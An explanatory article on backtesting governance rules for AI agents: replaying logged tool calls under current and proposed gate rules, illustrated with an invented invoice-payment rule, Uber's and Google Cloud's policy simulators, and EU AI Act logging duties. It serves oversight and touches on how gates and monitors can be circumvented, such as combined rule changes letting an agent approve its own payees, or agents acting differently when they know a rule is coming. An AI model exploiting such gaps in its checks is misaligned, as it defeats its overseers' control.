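# Backtesting governance rules for AI agents on historical records before deployment

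## What it means to backtest a rule, and why a new rule is a hypothesis

Backtesting a governance rule for AI agents means applying a proposed rule to records of what those agents have already done and comparing the outcome with a prediction made beforehand. The purpose is to learn, before the rule governs live work, which harmful actions it would have stopped and how much harmless work it would have delayed.

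An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through other software, such as running commands or making payments. Each action it proposes is a tool call, which includes details such as the amount and payee of a payment. An episode is one complete run of an agent on a task, and may contain two tool calls or several hundred. The log is the stored record of past episodes.

A governance rule is a condition that determines what happens to an agent's proposed action: it goes ahead, it stops, the agent gets a refusal, or a human decides. The gate is the software that applies the rule to each tool call before the call runs. Because the gate uses the details of the call to decide, an analyst can do a replay, which means applying a new rule to logged tool calls to see what the gate would have decided, without running the calls again. A backtest is a replay whose results are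 scored against a stated prediction. The prediction matters as much as the replay because, without one, anyone who already likes the rule will tend to see its decisions as a success.

The word "backtest" comes from finance, where traders run a strategy over past prices to see what it would have earned. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Context Is Not Authority*, which is about AI agents in financial markets. Before an agent places a live trade, they may require evidence such as a "walk-forward backtest", in which each simulated decision uses only information available at the time.

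### An invented payment rule

In a hypothetical company, an agent pays suppliers' invoices. Under the current rule, the gate sends every payment over $2,500 to a human, who approves or rejects it, and lets the rest through. A manager proposes replacing this with a rule that sends a payment to a human only if it is over $1,000 and goes to a new payee, one the company has never paid before. She reasons that a fraudster with a fake invoice usually needs the company to pay a new payee, and will keep the amount below any limit he knows of.

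| Payment (invented example) | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 or less, any payee | Goes through | Goes through |
| Over $1,000 and up to $2,500, new payee | Goes through | To a human |
| Over $1,000 and up to $2,500, known payee | Goes through | Goes through |
| Over $2,500, new payee | To a human | To a human |
| Over $2,500, known payee | To a human | Goes through |

The old and new rules treat two kinds of payment differently. The new rule stops payments between $1,000 and $2,500 to new payees, which the old rule allowed, counting a payment that waits for a human as stopped. The new rule also allows payments over $2,500 to known payees, which the old rule stopped. A manager who thinks her new rule is stricter may not notice that it would let a $40,000 payment to a long-standing supplier go out without anyone looking at it.

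### The predictions inside the rule

The text of the proposed rule is an instruction, and an instruction is neither true nor false. The manager's case for adopting it is different, because it depends on claims about what the rule will do. Written out for the invented company, with figures that the manager has to choose, there are two:

- **The harm prediction.** Of the logged payments that the company later found to be fraudulent, the proposed rule sends at least 80 percent to a human, and more than the current rule does. The prediction fails if over a fifth of the fraudulent payments go through, or if the current rule catches as many or more.
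- **The workload prediction.** Of the harmless payments in the log, the proposed rule sends no more than 3 percent to a human. A share above 3 percent refutes it.

A harmless payment that the rule would stop is a false alarm, and a fraudulent one that it would let through is a miss. The rule has to meet both the harm prediction and the workload prediction, because sending every payment to a human would meet the first and stopping nothing would meet the second. The harm prediction also covers payments that the proposed rule newly allows. For example, if a long-standing supplier has been padding its invoices, the rule may release payments that a human used to see.

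The view that policies contain testable claims owes a good deal to the philosopher Karl Popper, who developed his account of testing for the natural sciences and then applied it to politics. Bryan Magee, a British broadcaster who wrote an introduction to Popper in 1973, described the political side in a later text, reproduced in the blog post *Magee on Popper* (2010). He wrote that a policy rests largely on "empirical hypotheses" of the form "if we want to achieve x we must do A". Magee thought such hypotheses were nearly always flawed and sometimes completely wrong, so he thought it sensible to criticise them as hard as circumstances allow before committing real resources, and to keep watching for unwanted consequences after launch. The idea, he wrote, is "to sacrifice hypotheses rather than human beings or valuable resources". A replay suits the stage before launch well because it takes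 some computing and an analyst's time, and a bad rule can fail in it without leaving any supplier unpaid.

Popper's account also explains why we learn more from a backtest when the rule fails. Passing tests can't prove a general claim, however many it passes, but a failure can count heavily against it. Even if the payment rule catches 85 percent of last year's fraud, it may do worse next year because the fraud may look different. But if it catches only 40 percent, the manager already has a reason to rewrite it.

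A rule can fail a backtest only if someone has said in advance what would count as failure. Povey, writing on evidence-based policy, recalls Popper's contrast between Marxist social theory, which Popper thought compatible with any evidence, and Einstein's general relativity, where it was clear before the experiment which results would support the theory and which would count against it. A manager who runs the replay first, finds that her rule caught 60 percent, and then declares 60 percent a good result has not tested the rule.

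Even a clear failure needs interpreting, because a theory always comes with background assumptions and a negative result does not show whether the theory or an assumption is wrong. *Policies as Theories* (Majone, 1980) makes this point about public policy, drawing on later philosophy of science. Suppose the payment rule misses its 80 percent. The $1,000 limit may be too high, or the accounts department may have marked ordinary billing disputes as fraud. The log may also list two companies with similar names as one supplier, so that the replay treats a new payee as known and lets the payment through. The refutation is still useful, but the manager should check the records before she discards the rule.

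### Campbell's experimental administrators

In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the psychologist Donald Campbell asked why governments so seldom learn whether their reforms work. He wanted them to try programmes out and then keep, change or drop them on the evidence. He thought they failed to do this for political reasons. Advocates present a reform as certain to succeed, so an official who measures the outcome honestly risks his job. Campbell called such officials "trapped administrators". He proposed that they instead stress how serious the problem is and promise to try Policy A for five years, with Policy B ready in case A brings no improvement.

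Anyone who writes rules for agents can fall into the same trap. A head of payments who has told the board that a new rule will end invoice fraud cannot welcome a replay in which the rule fails. They could welcome that result if they had instead told the board that invoice fraud is serious and that two candidate rules are ready for testing.

Campbell's main illustration shows how easily a reform can look successful. After a record number of traffic deaths in 1955, Governor Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut cracked down severely on speeding. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and he announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross looked at a longer series of figures and found that the drop was only slightly larger than several earlier and later ones. They also noted that the crackdown had followed an exceptionally bad year. Fluctuating figures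 tend to fall back after an extreme, so part of the improvement would have happened anyway. They concluded that the crackdown had had some effect only after comparing Connecticut with four similar states over several years.

A company that introduces a payment rule after its worst month of fraud and then compares that month with the next repeats Ribicoff's mistake. A replay avoids this error because it applies the current and proposed rules to the same months, so the difference between their decisions cannot come from one month having been worse than another. However, a replay cannot show how people would respond to the proposed rule, because the logged payments were made before it existed. Campbell's figures did include people's responses, because he was studying a reform in force. Arrests for driving with a suspended licence rose markedly, and judges may have become more lenient.

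### Refutation conditions written before a replay

Tang and colleagues explicitly set the conditions for testing an agent system before replaying any records. They propose SAGE-Fin, a control layer that checks a financial agent's proposed actions before they take effect. The agent cannot send an order, make a commitment to a customer or install a new risk policy unless SAGE-Fin finds a "receipt", a record that authorises exactly that action and is still valid when the action happens. They plan to replay past risk events, orders and manual reviews. For this replay, they list six properties the system must have, each with the observation that would falsify it.

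Some of these properties are easy to state in plain terms. A record that only reserves budget for a trade must not authorise the trade, and a single case in which it does refutes the property. Permission must lapse when its conditions fail, so a trade that proceeds after its approval has expired, or after losses have passed the agreed limit, is also a refutation. Missing or stale evidence must reduce or block what the agent may do. A policy drafted in conversation must not take effect until it has its own deployment receipt.

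Tang and colleagues say that the protocol "contributes no result" so far. They do report that the reference version of the system gave the expected decision in all 616 test cases. Because they wrote both the rules and the expected answers, they describe this as conformance and do not claim independent accuracy. The planned replay would be a harder test because it would use past events and labels from independent reviewers.

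However, all six conditions concern the mechanism. In the invented company, the equivalent condition would be that the gate never lets a $1,400 payment to a new payee through without a human. One counterexample would refute that and reveal a fault in the software, but it would not show whether $1,000 is a sensible limit. Tang and colleagues list "false blocks", their term for false alarms, among the quantities to measure in future, and set no maximum for them. Their protocol therefore has no equivalent of the payment rule's workload prediction. Their six conditions are a good model for when to write refutation conditions and how definite to make them, but a company that copied them would still have to add its own numbers for harm prevented and work obstructed.

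### Rules adopted from duty

The most serious objection to calling a new rule a hypothesis is that some rules are not adopted for their predicted effects. For example, a company may forbid its agent to pay anyone on a government sanctions list because the law requires it. If a replay of five years of payments found none that the rule would have stopped, the company would rightly keep the rule. The result would not refute the rule, because the rule never depended on a forecast.

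Majone generalizes the objection. He observes that in law, public administration and increasingly business, people accept decisions because they agree on the procedure for making them, without anyone having shown that the decisions produce good outcomes. He says a test by outcomes would need an effect large enough to detect among other influences, a well-tested theory connecting the means to the end, and agreement about the goal. Many rules that people adopt from duty fall well short of these requirements, but the invented payment rule comes fairly close, since everyone at the company wants to avoid paying fake invoices and can count them afterwards.

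The objection is right about the broad version of the claim. Whether to obey the sanctions law is not an empirical question, so a backtest can't help answer it. But a gate can only apply a condition that somebody has written to carry out that duty, and whoever writes the condition is predicting that it will pick out the intended cases. Majone's account of how policies develop allows for this distinction. He describes a core of values that the participants agree to shield from criticism, surrounded by administrative arrangements that they revise all the time. His example is the British National Health Service, where the principle of care according to need stays fixed while particular charges remain open to argument. Obedience to the sanctions law is likewise part of the core, while the arrangements include whether the gate compares names letter by letter or also looks for aliases.

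A replay can show that a rule's wording fails to implement a legal duty. A lawyer marks the logged payments that the law covers, without seeing what the gate would have decided, and an analyst compares those marks with the gate's decisions. If a listed firm appears in the log under another transliteration of its name and the gate lets the payment through, the wording has failed, but the legal duty is unchanged.

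Such gaps are common in sentences that read well. Tang and colleagues point out that the instruction to "block strategies when drawdown exceeds five percent" does not specify the period over which to measure drawdown, the fall in value from an earlier peak. The payment rule has the same kind of gap. If a long-standing supplier writes to say that its bank account has changed, the manager almost certainly meant her rule to catch the next payment, because a fraudster posing as the supplier would write the same thing. But a gate that recognises payees by name will treat the supplier as known and allow the payment. Replaying the rule over logged payments with changed account details would reveal the problem.

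The replay can do this only if the log contains such payments and someone with the authority can say what the rule's authors meant. If the authors disagree about whether a changed account makes a new payee, a replay will show them how many payments the answer affects, but they will still have to choose an interpretation.

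## What the records must contain

To test whether the payment rule catches a supplier's changed bank account, a replay needs a log that includes the account number for each payment. Other rules depend on other details, and if the log lacks one of them, the replay can't determine what the gate would have decided. The table lists the fields that a replay and its scoring need, and what the invented company could not test without each.

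| Field | What the company cannot test without it (invented examples) |
|---|---|
| Actor: which agent acted, and on whose authority | A rule that only the accounts agent may pay invoices |
| Action and arguments: the tool call with its details | Any limit on the amount |
| Context: facts from outside the tool call | The condition that the payee is new |
| Order and time | A limit of three payments a day to one payee |
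| Rule version in force | Whether a logged payment went through under the current rule or an older one |
| Decision: what the gate did, and what the human then did | Whether the new rule would release payments that a human rejected |
| Outcome: what the payment turned out to be | The prediction that the rule catches 80 percent of fraud |

### The tool call and the facts around it

When several agents share one login, the log shows only the login, not which agent acted. The replay also needs records of authority. For example, if a rule lets an agent pay only invoices that a budget holder has approved, the records must include the approval as well as the payment.

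A log may record a tool call's arguments in a form that can't be used for replay. CapFence is a gate for AI agents, and an example rule in its *Replayability* documentation requires approval for amounts over 1,000. Each log entry includes a hash of the arguments, but storing the arguments themselves is optional. A hash is a short code computed from data. Changing $1,400 to $1,500 produces a completely different hash, so an auditor who has the original payment can confirm that nobody has altered it. But the hash of a large payment looks no different from the hash of a small one, so a company that stores only hashes cannot replay an amount limit. The sample file in CapFence's *Replay Demo* avoids this problem by recording the amount of a transfer, 5,000 US dollars, in plain figures.

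Logs often contain enough information to replay only one kind of rule. NVIDIA's *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions* (2026), a vendor's page about its OpenShell software, promises logs "with full context" and lists their fields as the destination host, the port, the program that made the connection and whether the gate allowed it. Those fields are enough to replay a rule about which servers an agent may contact, but not a rule about what the agent may send to them.

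Companies are most likely to get the context field wrong, because the missing fact often seems easy to look up later. If an analyst at the invented company replayed last year's payments using today's supplier list, every payee would count as known, because the list now includes everyone the company paid last year. The replay would then show the proposed rule stopping nothing. The analyst needs the list as it stood at each payment. She could rebuild it from the payment history if that goes back far enough, but it is safer for the gate to record "new payee: yes" at the time.

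*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which analyses what logs can establish about a proposed change to an agent, requires the full record to contain every input to the old and new rules, so that each rule gives the same decision every time an analyst applies it. If a rule uses a risk score from a second AI model, the record must contain that score. If a rule picks payments at random for inspection, the record must contain the seed, the number the software used to generate the random choice.

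Systems that control which people and programs may use which resources have the same difficulty. At Uber, access rules can depend on attributes drawn from other systems. Uber's tool for replaying proposed access rules does not yet support such rules, because it may not be able to reach the systems that store the attributes. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a similar tool that cannot evaluate conditional rules. In such cases, the tool reports the result as "unknown" and gives the reason. The invented company should do the same for a payment whose payee status is missing, because counting it as stopped or allowed would distort the score without anyone noticing.

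### Uber's deduplicated records

Uber wanted its tool to show people the effect of a rule change within a minute of proposing it. Its services exchange so much traffic that fetching the full logs takes far too long, so Uber copies them into a faster database. The copy keeps only the actor, action and resource, with one entry for each distinct combination. If one service made the same call to another 40,000 times last month, the copy has one entry for it, with no count or timestamps.

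One record of each kind of call is enough for the rules Uber mostly wants to test, because whether service A may call service B doesn't change from the first call to the last. Uber says that frequency and timing may matter in some situations, but that storing and searching this information takes a lot of resources. Similarly, when Google Cloud tests rules that deny access against past attempts, it uses only the most recent attempt by each user or program to use a given permission on a given resource. Limits on log size are one reason to keep fewer records. In Google Cloud's tool for rules that grant access, a simulation fails if the log contains more than 5,000 access attempts.

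A deduplicated log cannot be used to test rules about frequency or sequence. Suppose a fraudster in the invented company gets round the $1,000 limit by sending three invoices for $900 on the same afternoon. The manager might respond with a rule that totals each new payee's payments over a day. A deduplicated log would show the three payments as one entry, so the replay would have nothing to total. She also could not test a rule that holds any payment made within a day of a change to the supplier's bank details, because the log would not show which came first.

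Deduplication also makes it impossible to score the workload prediction, with its 3 percent limit on false alarms, because it removes the record of how often each combination of agent, action and payee occurred. If the replay shows that the rule would newly stop one combination, this could mean one extra review a year or several hundred. Uber only needs to know whether a change would cut off a service that somebody relies on, so a single occurrence is enough. A company can keep both the full log and a deduplicated copy, using the copy for quick checks and the full log for counts and for rules that depend on timing.

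### The rule in force, the decision and the outcome

Each log entry needs to record which version of the rule produced the decision. Uber warns that a logged result may reflect an older set of policies, so its tool does not use logged results as the baseline. Suppose the invented company lowered its limit from $5,000 to $2,500 in April. A $3,000 payment in March went through, and an identical one in May went to a human. Without the rule version, an analyst may mistake this difference for a fault in the gate.

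With an AI agent, other things besides the written rule can change from one log entry to the next. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), a benchmark for the records that agents leave, treats the policy behind an agent's decision as a combination of the model version, prompt template, catalogue of available tools, approval policy and release manifest, which lists what was in a given release. If the company also switched to a new model in April, the payments from before and after the switch come from different agents, and the log should show where the switch happened.

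The log must also record the human reviewer's decision and the reason for it. Suppose a reviewer rejected a $40,000 payment to a known payee because the invoice looked padded. The company lost nothing, so an outcome field that only records losses would mark the payment as harmless. If the proposed rule released it, the replay would count that as an improvement, when the rule had missed a bad payment. The reviewer's decision and reason are the only evidence of what was wrong with the payment.

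Outcomes usually become known late. The company may learn of a fraud only weeks after the payment, when the real supplier asks why it has not been paid. Somebody then has to add the finding to the original entry, which requires an identifier that links the complaint to the payment.

### Harm before or after the stop

A log that records only one outcome for a whole episode can be too coarse, even if that outcome is correct. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an episode of four tool calls, which a monitoring model scores for risk at 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A proposed gate would end the episode at the first score above 0.94, before the third call ran. The gate would have prevented the harm if the fourth call caused it, but would have acted too late if the second did. The log can't show which happened because it records that the episode caused harm but not when.

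From this they conclude that, in general, a log suffices only if it never gives the same entry to two episodes that would add different amounts to the estimate of harm under the new rule. When the old and new rules agree at every step, an episode adds the harm that actually happened. When the new rule stops an episode, the episode adds the harm done before the stop, plus any loss the company has decided to assign to stopping.

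The same condition also allows smaller logs, because a company can drop a field if doing so merges only episodes that count the same. The proof assumes that only the rule changes in the system, and that the agent does not act differently because it knows the rule is coming. It covers only the part of the estimate from episodes where the rules agree throughout or the new rule ends the run, not what an agent does after a refusal.

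Zhao and colleagues then measured how much the timing of harm matters. Using 300 held-out episodes in which an agent ran commands in a sandbox, they calculated a ceiling on harm under a stricter gate, meaning the highest rate of harmful episodes that the evidence could not rule out at 95 percent confidence. The ceiling was 0.064 when the log recorded harm step by step. Without that field it was 0.159, because the calculation had to allow for harm having come before the stop. For a second log, the ceilings were 0.051 with the field and 0.111 without it. A company willing to accept harm in up to 10 percent of episodes could approve the gate on either log only if the log included that field.

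The field mattered much more than the bulk of the log. A reduced record with only the risk scores, the harm and cost at each step, and the final outcome gave the same ceiling as the full record. Labelling the harm at every step was easy in these episodes because an automatic checker did it with four fixed rules, but a company looking for invoice fraud has to investigate to get a label.

A larger log would not make up for the missing field. Suppose that 100 of the invented company's 1,000 logged runs each contain a fraudulent payment that the new rule would allow and a harmless payment that it would stop. If a stop ends the run and the log does not give the order of the payments, the rule might prevent all 100 frauds or none of them. With a million runs in the same proportions, it might prevent 100,000 frauds or none. The company could use the extra runs to estimate more precisely how common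 the ambiguous runs are, but it still would not know which payment came first. More episodes would have lowered the 0.159 somewhat, since part of any such ceiling is allowance for chance, but the part due to missing timing would have stayed. The company has to start recording the order, or recover it from another source such as its bank statements.

### Logs that only look complete

An auditor may check only whether a company keeps a log. Solozobov calls the mistake behind this the "container fallacy", and DEMM-Bench measures how inaccurate such checks are. He constructed 64 cases, each containing an agent's decision and the records it left, and degraded records in predefined ways. The benchmark tests whether the records in each case establish properties such as who acted, under what authority, under which policy and on what basis.

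Checks that only looked for a trace, a step-by-step record of the run, overclaimed in 75 percent of the cases, meaning they passed records that lacked the information needed to answer the questions. Checks that looked for a ledger overclaimed in 50 percent. A method that checked each property separately was cautious but not very accurate. It never overclaimed, and its average accuracy was 56.25 percent.

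These figures deserve limited weight. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, the cases are synthetic, and the correct answers follow from the rules he used to build them. The 75 percent depends on how many cases he chose to damage and how, so it doesn't estimate how often real logs are inadequate. A company can learn more about its own log by applying the proposed rule by hand to twenty logged payments and noting each fact that someone has to look up elsewhere.

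### Privacy and retention

A log that is good for replay also records people's business in detail. Payment entries contain names and bank details, and the text of an invoice may reveal much more. Zhao and colleagues point out that step-by-step records can contain user data, which is subject to rules on access and retention. They add that a company can use their condition to check whether a log trimmed for privacy would still be sufficient.

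How much detail the records must keep depends on the rule being tested. The invented company could replace each amount with one of three bands: up to $1,000, over $1,000 and up to $2,500, and over $2,500. Its current and proposed rules would still decide every payment the same way, but the manager could not later use the log to test a limit of $1,500. Similarly, if each payee's name were replaced with a consistent code, the gate could still recognise a new payee, but a rule that compares names with a sanctions list would not work. Since nobody knows which rules they will want to test next year, there is a case for keeping full records briefly under tight access and trimmed ones for longer.

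Short retention also causes errors. Uber's tool uses 30 days of logs for detailed access rules and 90 days for broader ones, and Google's uses 90 days. That may be enough for services that call one another all day. But an insurer that the invented company pays every January would look like a new payee in a 90-day log, and if a fraud came to light after five months, there would be no entry left to mark as fraudulent.

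### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, but not to record everything a replay needs. The requirement applies to high-risk systems, meaning those used in areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and those connected with products covered by the laws in Annex I. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably falls outside both groups.

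According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, or monitoring its operation. The article sets minimum fields, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification. Other systems could meet the general duty with a log that omits the rule version or the arguments of a tool call.

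Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require providers and deployers to keep logs. A provider develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses one under its own authority (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under Article 19, providers must keep automatically generated logs that are under their control (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*). Deployers must keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*). Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

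None of these three duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Most systems on the market or in service by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

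## How a proposed rule is replayed over past actions

Once the log has the fields a rule needs, the analyst turns the written rule into a test that a computer can apply to each entry. The invented company's proposed rule sends payments over $1,000 to new payees to a human. As a test, it fits on one line:

```
hold the payment if amount_usd > 1000 and payee_is_new
```

The analyst has to settle details that the sentence leaves open before writing that line. A payment of exactly $1,000 goes through. Payments in euros need an exchange rate, presumably that day's. "New" needs a definition, such as a supplier number the company has never completed a payment to, and the test needs a result for entries with no supplier number. The manager should approve these choices, because they are now part of her rule. She can then try the test on a few payments for which she already knows the correct result,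 such as $1,000.00 and $1,000.01 to a new payee.

Google Cloud gives similar advice to people who write rules for agents. One of its examples of a bad rule is "Don't give money back to angry shoppers outside of regular business hours." The word "angry" is vague, the hours have no time zone, and "money back" doesn't match the name of the refund tool's parameter, "refund_amount". One of its good examples limits account credits to $50 per interaction. A test of that rule has to add up the credits in each interaction, because an agent that gives a customer two $30 credits in one conversation breaks the limit even though each credit is under $50.

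### Rules about one action and rules about a sequence

Many rules for agents, like the credit limit, depend on what the agent did earlier. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) define a policy as a function with four inputs: the agent and its registered details, the steps it has taken so far in the episode, the action it proposes, and a shared record of what all the company's agents have done. The function returns a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the action would break the policy. Ordinary access control is a simple case that uses only the agent and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1. It can block an agent from sending any email, but it can't block only the emails sent after the agent has read confidential data.

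A rule's inputs determine how much of the log a replay has to process together. The first row below is the invented company's current rule, and the others follow examples from Kaptein and colleagues.

| Rule | What it depends on | What the replay must process |
|---|---|---|
| Payments over $2,500 go to a human | The proposed action | Each entry by itself, in any order |
| High-risk agents need human approval before any external action | Earlier steps in the same episode | Each episode from its first step |
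| An agent that has seen one side of a confidential deal may not deal with the other side | What the agent has accessed, including through other agents | The entries of all agents, merged in order of time |

A replay can keep a few running values for each task instead of rereading the whole history at every step. Kaptein and colleagues propose this approach, with values such as the number of steps so far, whether a human has given approval, and the most sensitive data the agent has read. They say such values are enough for all eight of their example policies.

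They also warn that rules can interact. Their formula for the chance that an action breaks at least one policy is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, where each p is one policy's score. If four policies each give an action a score of 0.1, the combined score is 0.34. A fifth policy with the same score raises it to 0.41. A gate that stops everything above 0.4 would then stop the action, although no single policy gave it a high score. When a gate combines scores this way, the analyst should replay the complete set of rules with and without the new one, because replaying the new rule alone would miss this effect.

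The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, which develops this kind of software. They acknowledge that Kyvvu's scores are severity ratings that nobody has yet checked against real violation rates. They think most rules that organisations want are simpler yes-or-no thresholds, which are also the easiest to replay.

### The replay algorithm

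For a rule with fixed conditions, the whole procedure is short:

```
entries = log entries that either rule could affect, oldest first
memory_current, memory_proposed = what was known on the first day

for each entry in entries:
    old = current_rule(entry, memory_current)
    new = proposed_rule(entry, memory_proposed)

    if old or new is unknown:           list it as UNKNOWN
    else if old allows and new stops:   list it as NEWLY STOPPED
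    else if old stops and new allows:   list it as NEWLY ALLOWED
    else:                               count it as UNCHANGED

    update both memories with what the log shows happened
```

The software reruns only the gate's decision, not the agent. The replay in CapFence Labs' *Replay Engine Model* likewise applies a policy to the recorded details of an action without rerunning the model that proposed the action. The agent therefore cannot choose a different action.

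The analyst can leave out an entry only if both rules would treat it the same way and it doesn't affect later decisions under either rule. At the invented company, payments of $1,000 or less meet the first condition because both rules allow them. They fail the second if the analyst has to identify new payees from earlier payments, because even a $50 payment turns a new payee into a known one.

Rules with memory also need the entries in their original order. Suppose a supplier that the company has never paid sends an invoice for $400 on Monday and one for $1,800 on Thursday. If the software processes them in order, the $400 payment goes through, so the supplier is known by Thursday and the $1,800 payment goes through too. If it processed Thursday's entry first, it would hold the $1,800 payment. Replaying the entries in order also exposes a weakness in the manager's rule, since a fraudster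 could get a small invoice paid first and then send a large one.

The replay runs both the current rule and the proposed rule over the same log entries, so every difference between their decisions comes from the proposed change. Comparing the proposed rule with the logged decisions would also pick up earlier rule changes, because some of those decisions came from older rules, such as the $5,000 limit that the company had until April. A $3,000 payment to a new payee in March went through under that limit, but the current and proposed rules would both hold it. Compared with the log, the payment would look newly held.

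Google's simulator for rules that deny access instead compares the replay with the logged result. According to Google Cloud, it reports lost access if either the proposed change or another deny policy blocks an attempt that once succeeded, so the proposed change may not have caused every loss in the report.

The logged decisions are still useful for checking the replay itself. If the current rule was in force throughout a period, replaying it over that period's records should reproduce the gate's decisions. If the gate held 40 payments but the replay holds 52, the analyst has either mistranslated the rule or lost some of the facts it needs. She should find out which before replaying the proposed rule.

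### The payment rule over 10,000 payments

Suppose the invented company's log contains 10,000 attempted payments, all with the fields that both rules need. The current rule holds 40 of them. In the replay, the proposed rule stops 120 payments that the current rule allows, and allows 10 that the current rule holds. The following table shows the resulting counts.

| Invented example | Proposed rule lets through | Proposed rule holds | Total |
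|---|---|---|---|
| **Current rule lets through** | 9,840 | 120 | 9,960 |
| **Current rule holds** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 9,850 | 150 | 10,000 |

The proposed rule would have held 120 payments that the existing rule did not, all to new payees and over $1,000 and up to $2,500. It would have let through 10 payments that the existing rule held, all over $2,500 to known payees. Both rules hold the 30 payments over $2,500 to new payees. Under the proposed rule, reviewers would have had to check 150 payments instead of 40, nearly four times as many.

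The totals alone would mislead the manager, because 110 more held payments suggests a rule that is simply stricter. They don't show the 10 large payments that nobody would check any more, so the replay should list the differing payments as well as count them. With only 130 entries, someone can read the whole list, starting with the 10 newly allowed payments. Determining whether any of the 130 were fraudulent requires the outcome field.

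It matters that the log contains attempted payments, because a log of only completed payments would omit any that a reviewer had rejected. The replay might then find only 7 of the 10 newly allowed payments and miss the 3 that had something wrong with them.

### Google Cloud's Policy Simulator

Companies have replayed access rules in this way for some time, and Google Cloud's Policy Simulator follows the algorithm closely. It covers allow policies, which grant access to a company's cloud resources. Before removing someone's role, an administrator can check whether that person has been relying on it.

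The simulator retrieves access attempts from the last 90 days, replays them under the current policies and again under the proposed one, and reports the differences. Both replays include policies that a resource inherits. For example, if an administrator changes a folder's policy, the simulator also applies the policies of the organisation above it and the projects inside it.

Google Cloud's simulator can report results other than "revoked" and "gained". If it can determine the outcome under only one of the two policies, it reports access as "potentially revoked" or "potentially gained". If it can't determine the outcome under either policy, and the change might matter, it reports "access unknown". Apart from conditional rules, which the simulator can't evaluate, the usual cause of this uncertainty is that the administrator running the simulation lacks permission to see something, such as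 the members of a group, so a colleague with wider permissions might get a definite answer from the same log.

The invented company's 10,000 payments would exceed the simulator's limit of 5,000 entries, so the simulation would fail. Failing is inconvenient, but safer than replaying only the first 5,000 and presenting the result as complete.

In Google's cloud, a program can give another program a temporary credential with some of its own permissions. If an administrator takes a role away from the first program, the second may lose access too, but the simulator doesn't report this. Agents that hand subtasks to other agents can create the same dependence, so a replay of a rule about the payment agent should include entries made by any other agent acting on its authority.

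### Uber's simulator and the outage behind it

Uber built its simulator after a service owner changed an access policy by mistake and Uber Eats customers could no longer modify their orders. The policy controlled access to an important gateway service, through which other services communicate. Companies commonly limit such damage by releasing a policy to one part of the system at a time. Uber found this insufficient, because a badly configured rollback trigger or an unusual pattern of traffic can let a faulty policy reach the whole system before anyone notices.

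The simulator therefore runs before the change takes effect. It builds two temporary copies of the authorisation engine, the software that decides whether to grant access. The first copy, the reference engine, has the current policies, and the second adds the proposed change. Both run inside the service where people edit policies, so nothing reaches the live system. The simulator fetches only log entries that the change could affect, filtered by service, resource, action, and whether the change concerns people or programs. It replays them on both engines and compares the results. A report is ready in about 30 seconds.

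Whoever proposes a change can wait for the report or submit the change without it. A reviewer sees the report beside the proposed change and can run the simulation again, since other people may have changed related policies in the meantime. Reviewers can also simulate several pending changes together. This would help the invented company if one manager proposed to stop holding payments to known payees and another proposed to let the agent itself add suppliers to the known list. Each change may look harmless in its own replay, but together they would let the agent approve its own payees.

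Uber automatically simulates a change only when it removes someone's access. These changes, about 10 percent of the total, are the ones that can cause an outage. Uber acknowledges that many of the other 90 percent could grant more access than intended. Its choice makes sense for a company worried about outages, but a company worried about what its agents might do should give at least as much attention to newly allowed actions.

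### Tools for replaying agents' tool calls

Several software tools now apply the same method to AI agents. They mainly add a log format made up of tool calls and their arguments, and gate decisions beyond yes or no. This description is based on the developers' own documentation, which explains what the tools are for but contains no evidence of how well they work.

Aegis' *Policy as Code for AI Agents* describes a command that replays logged actions under an old and a new policy and separates newly blocked actions from those that now need approval. In its sample report, 12 of 247 actions are newly blocked, 8 newly require approval and 227 are unchanged. A developer can set the command to automatically reject any policy change that would newly block a logged action. The documentation doesn't mention a similar check for newly allowed actions, so the invented company would have to add one to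 catch its 10 large payments.

ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* describes a replay that processes tool calls one at a time in their logged order, so that rules which count earlier failures work properly. It runs only the policy rules. Rate limiters, approval steps and detectors of malicious instructions stay off, so an action that one of those would have stopped may appear in the results as allowed. One of its code examples compares two policies by subtracting their numbers of denials and labels the result "stricter" or "more permissive". Applied to held payments at the invented company, that method would report a difference of 110 and nothing else.

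An example in CapFence's documentation shows how replaying a single action can mislead. The first sample policy requires approval for transfers over 1,000, and the second refuses transfers over 2,500. A replayed transfer of 5,000 goes from needing approval to being refused, so the second policy looks stricter. But if the policies contain no other rules, a transfer of 1,500 that used to need approval would now be allowed without it.

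### Rules judged by a language model

Some rules are hard to reduce to fixed conditions. Suppose a company wants to hold any payment whose invoice "describes work the company is unlikely to have ordered". It could have a language model read each invoice and decide. The replay algorithm stays the same, but the model may give different answers about the same invoice, so some differences between the results of the current and proposed rules may be due to chance.

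In Google's semantic governance policies, which are in preview, an administrator writes a rule in plain English. When an agent's model proposes a tool call, the system sends a second model the call, the rule, the user's request, the conversation so far and the list of available tools. According to Google Cloud, the second model applies the rule as written, without translating it into code, and returns ALLOW or DENY with a reason. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* gives the example of a company that lets its finance agent send unreleased quarterly results only to internal addresses. The second model allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor.

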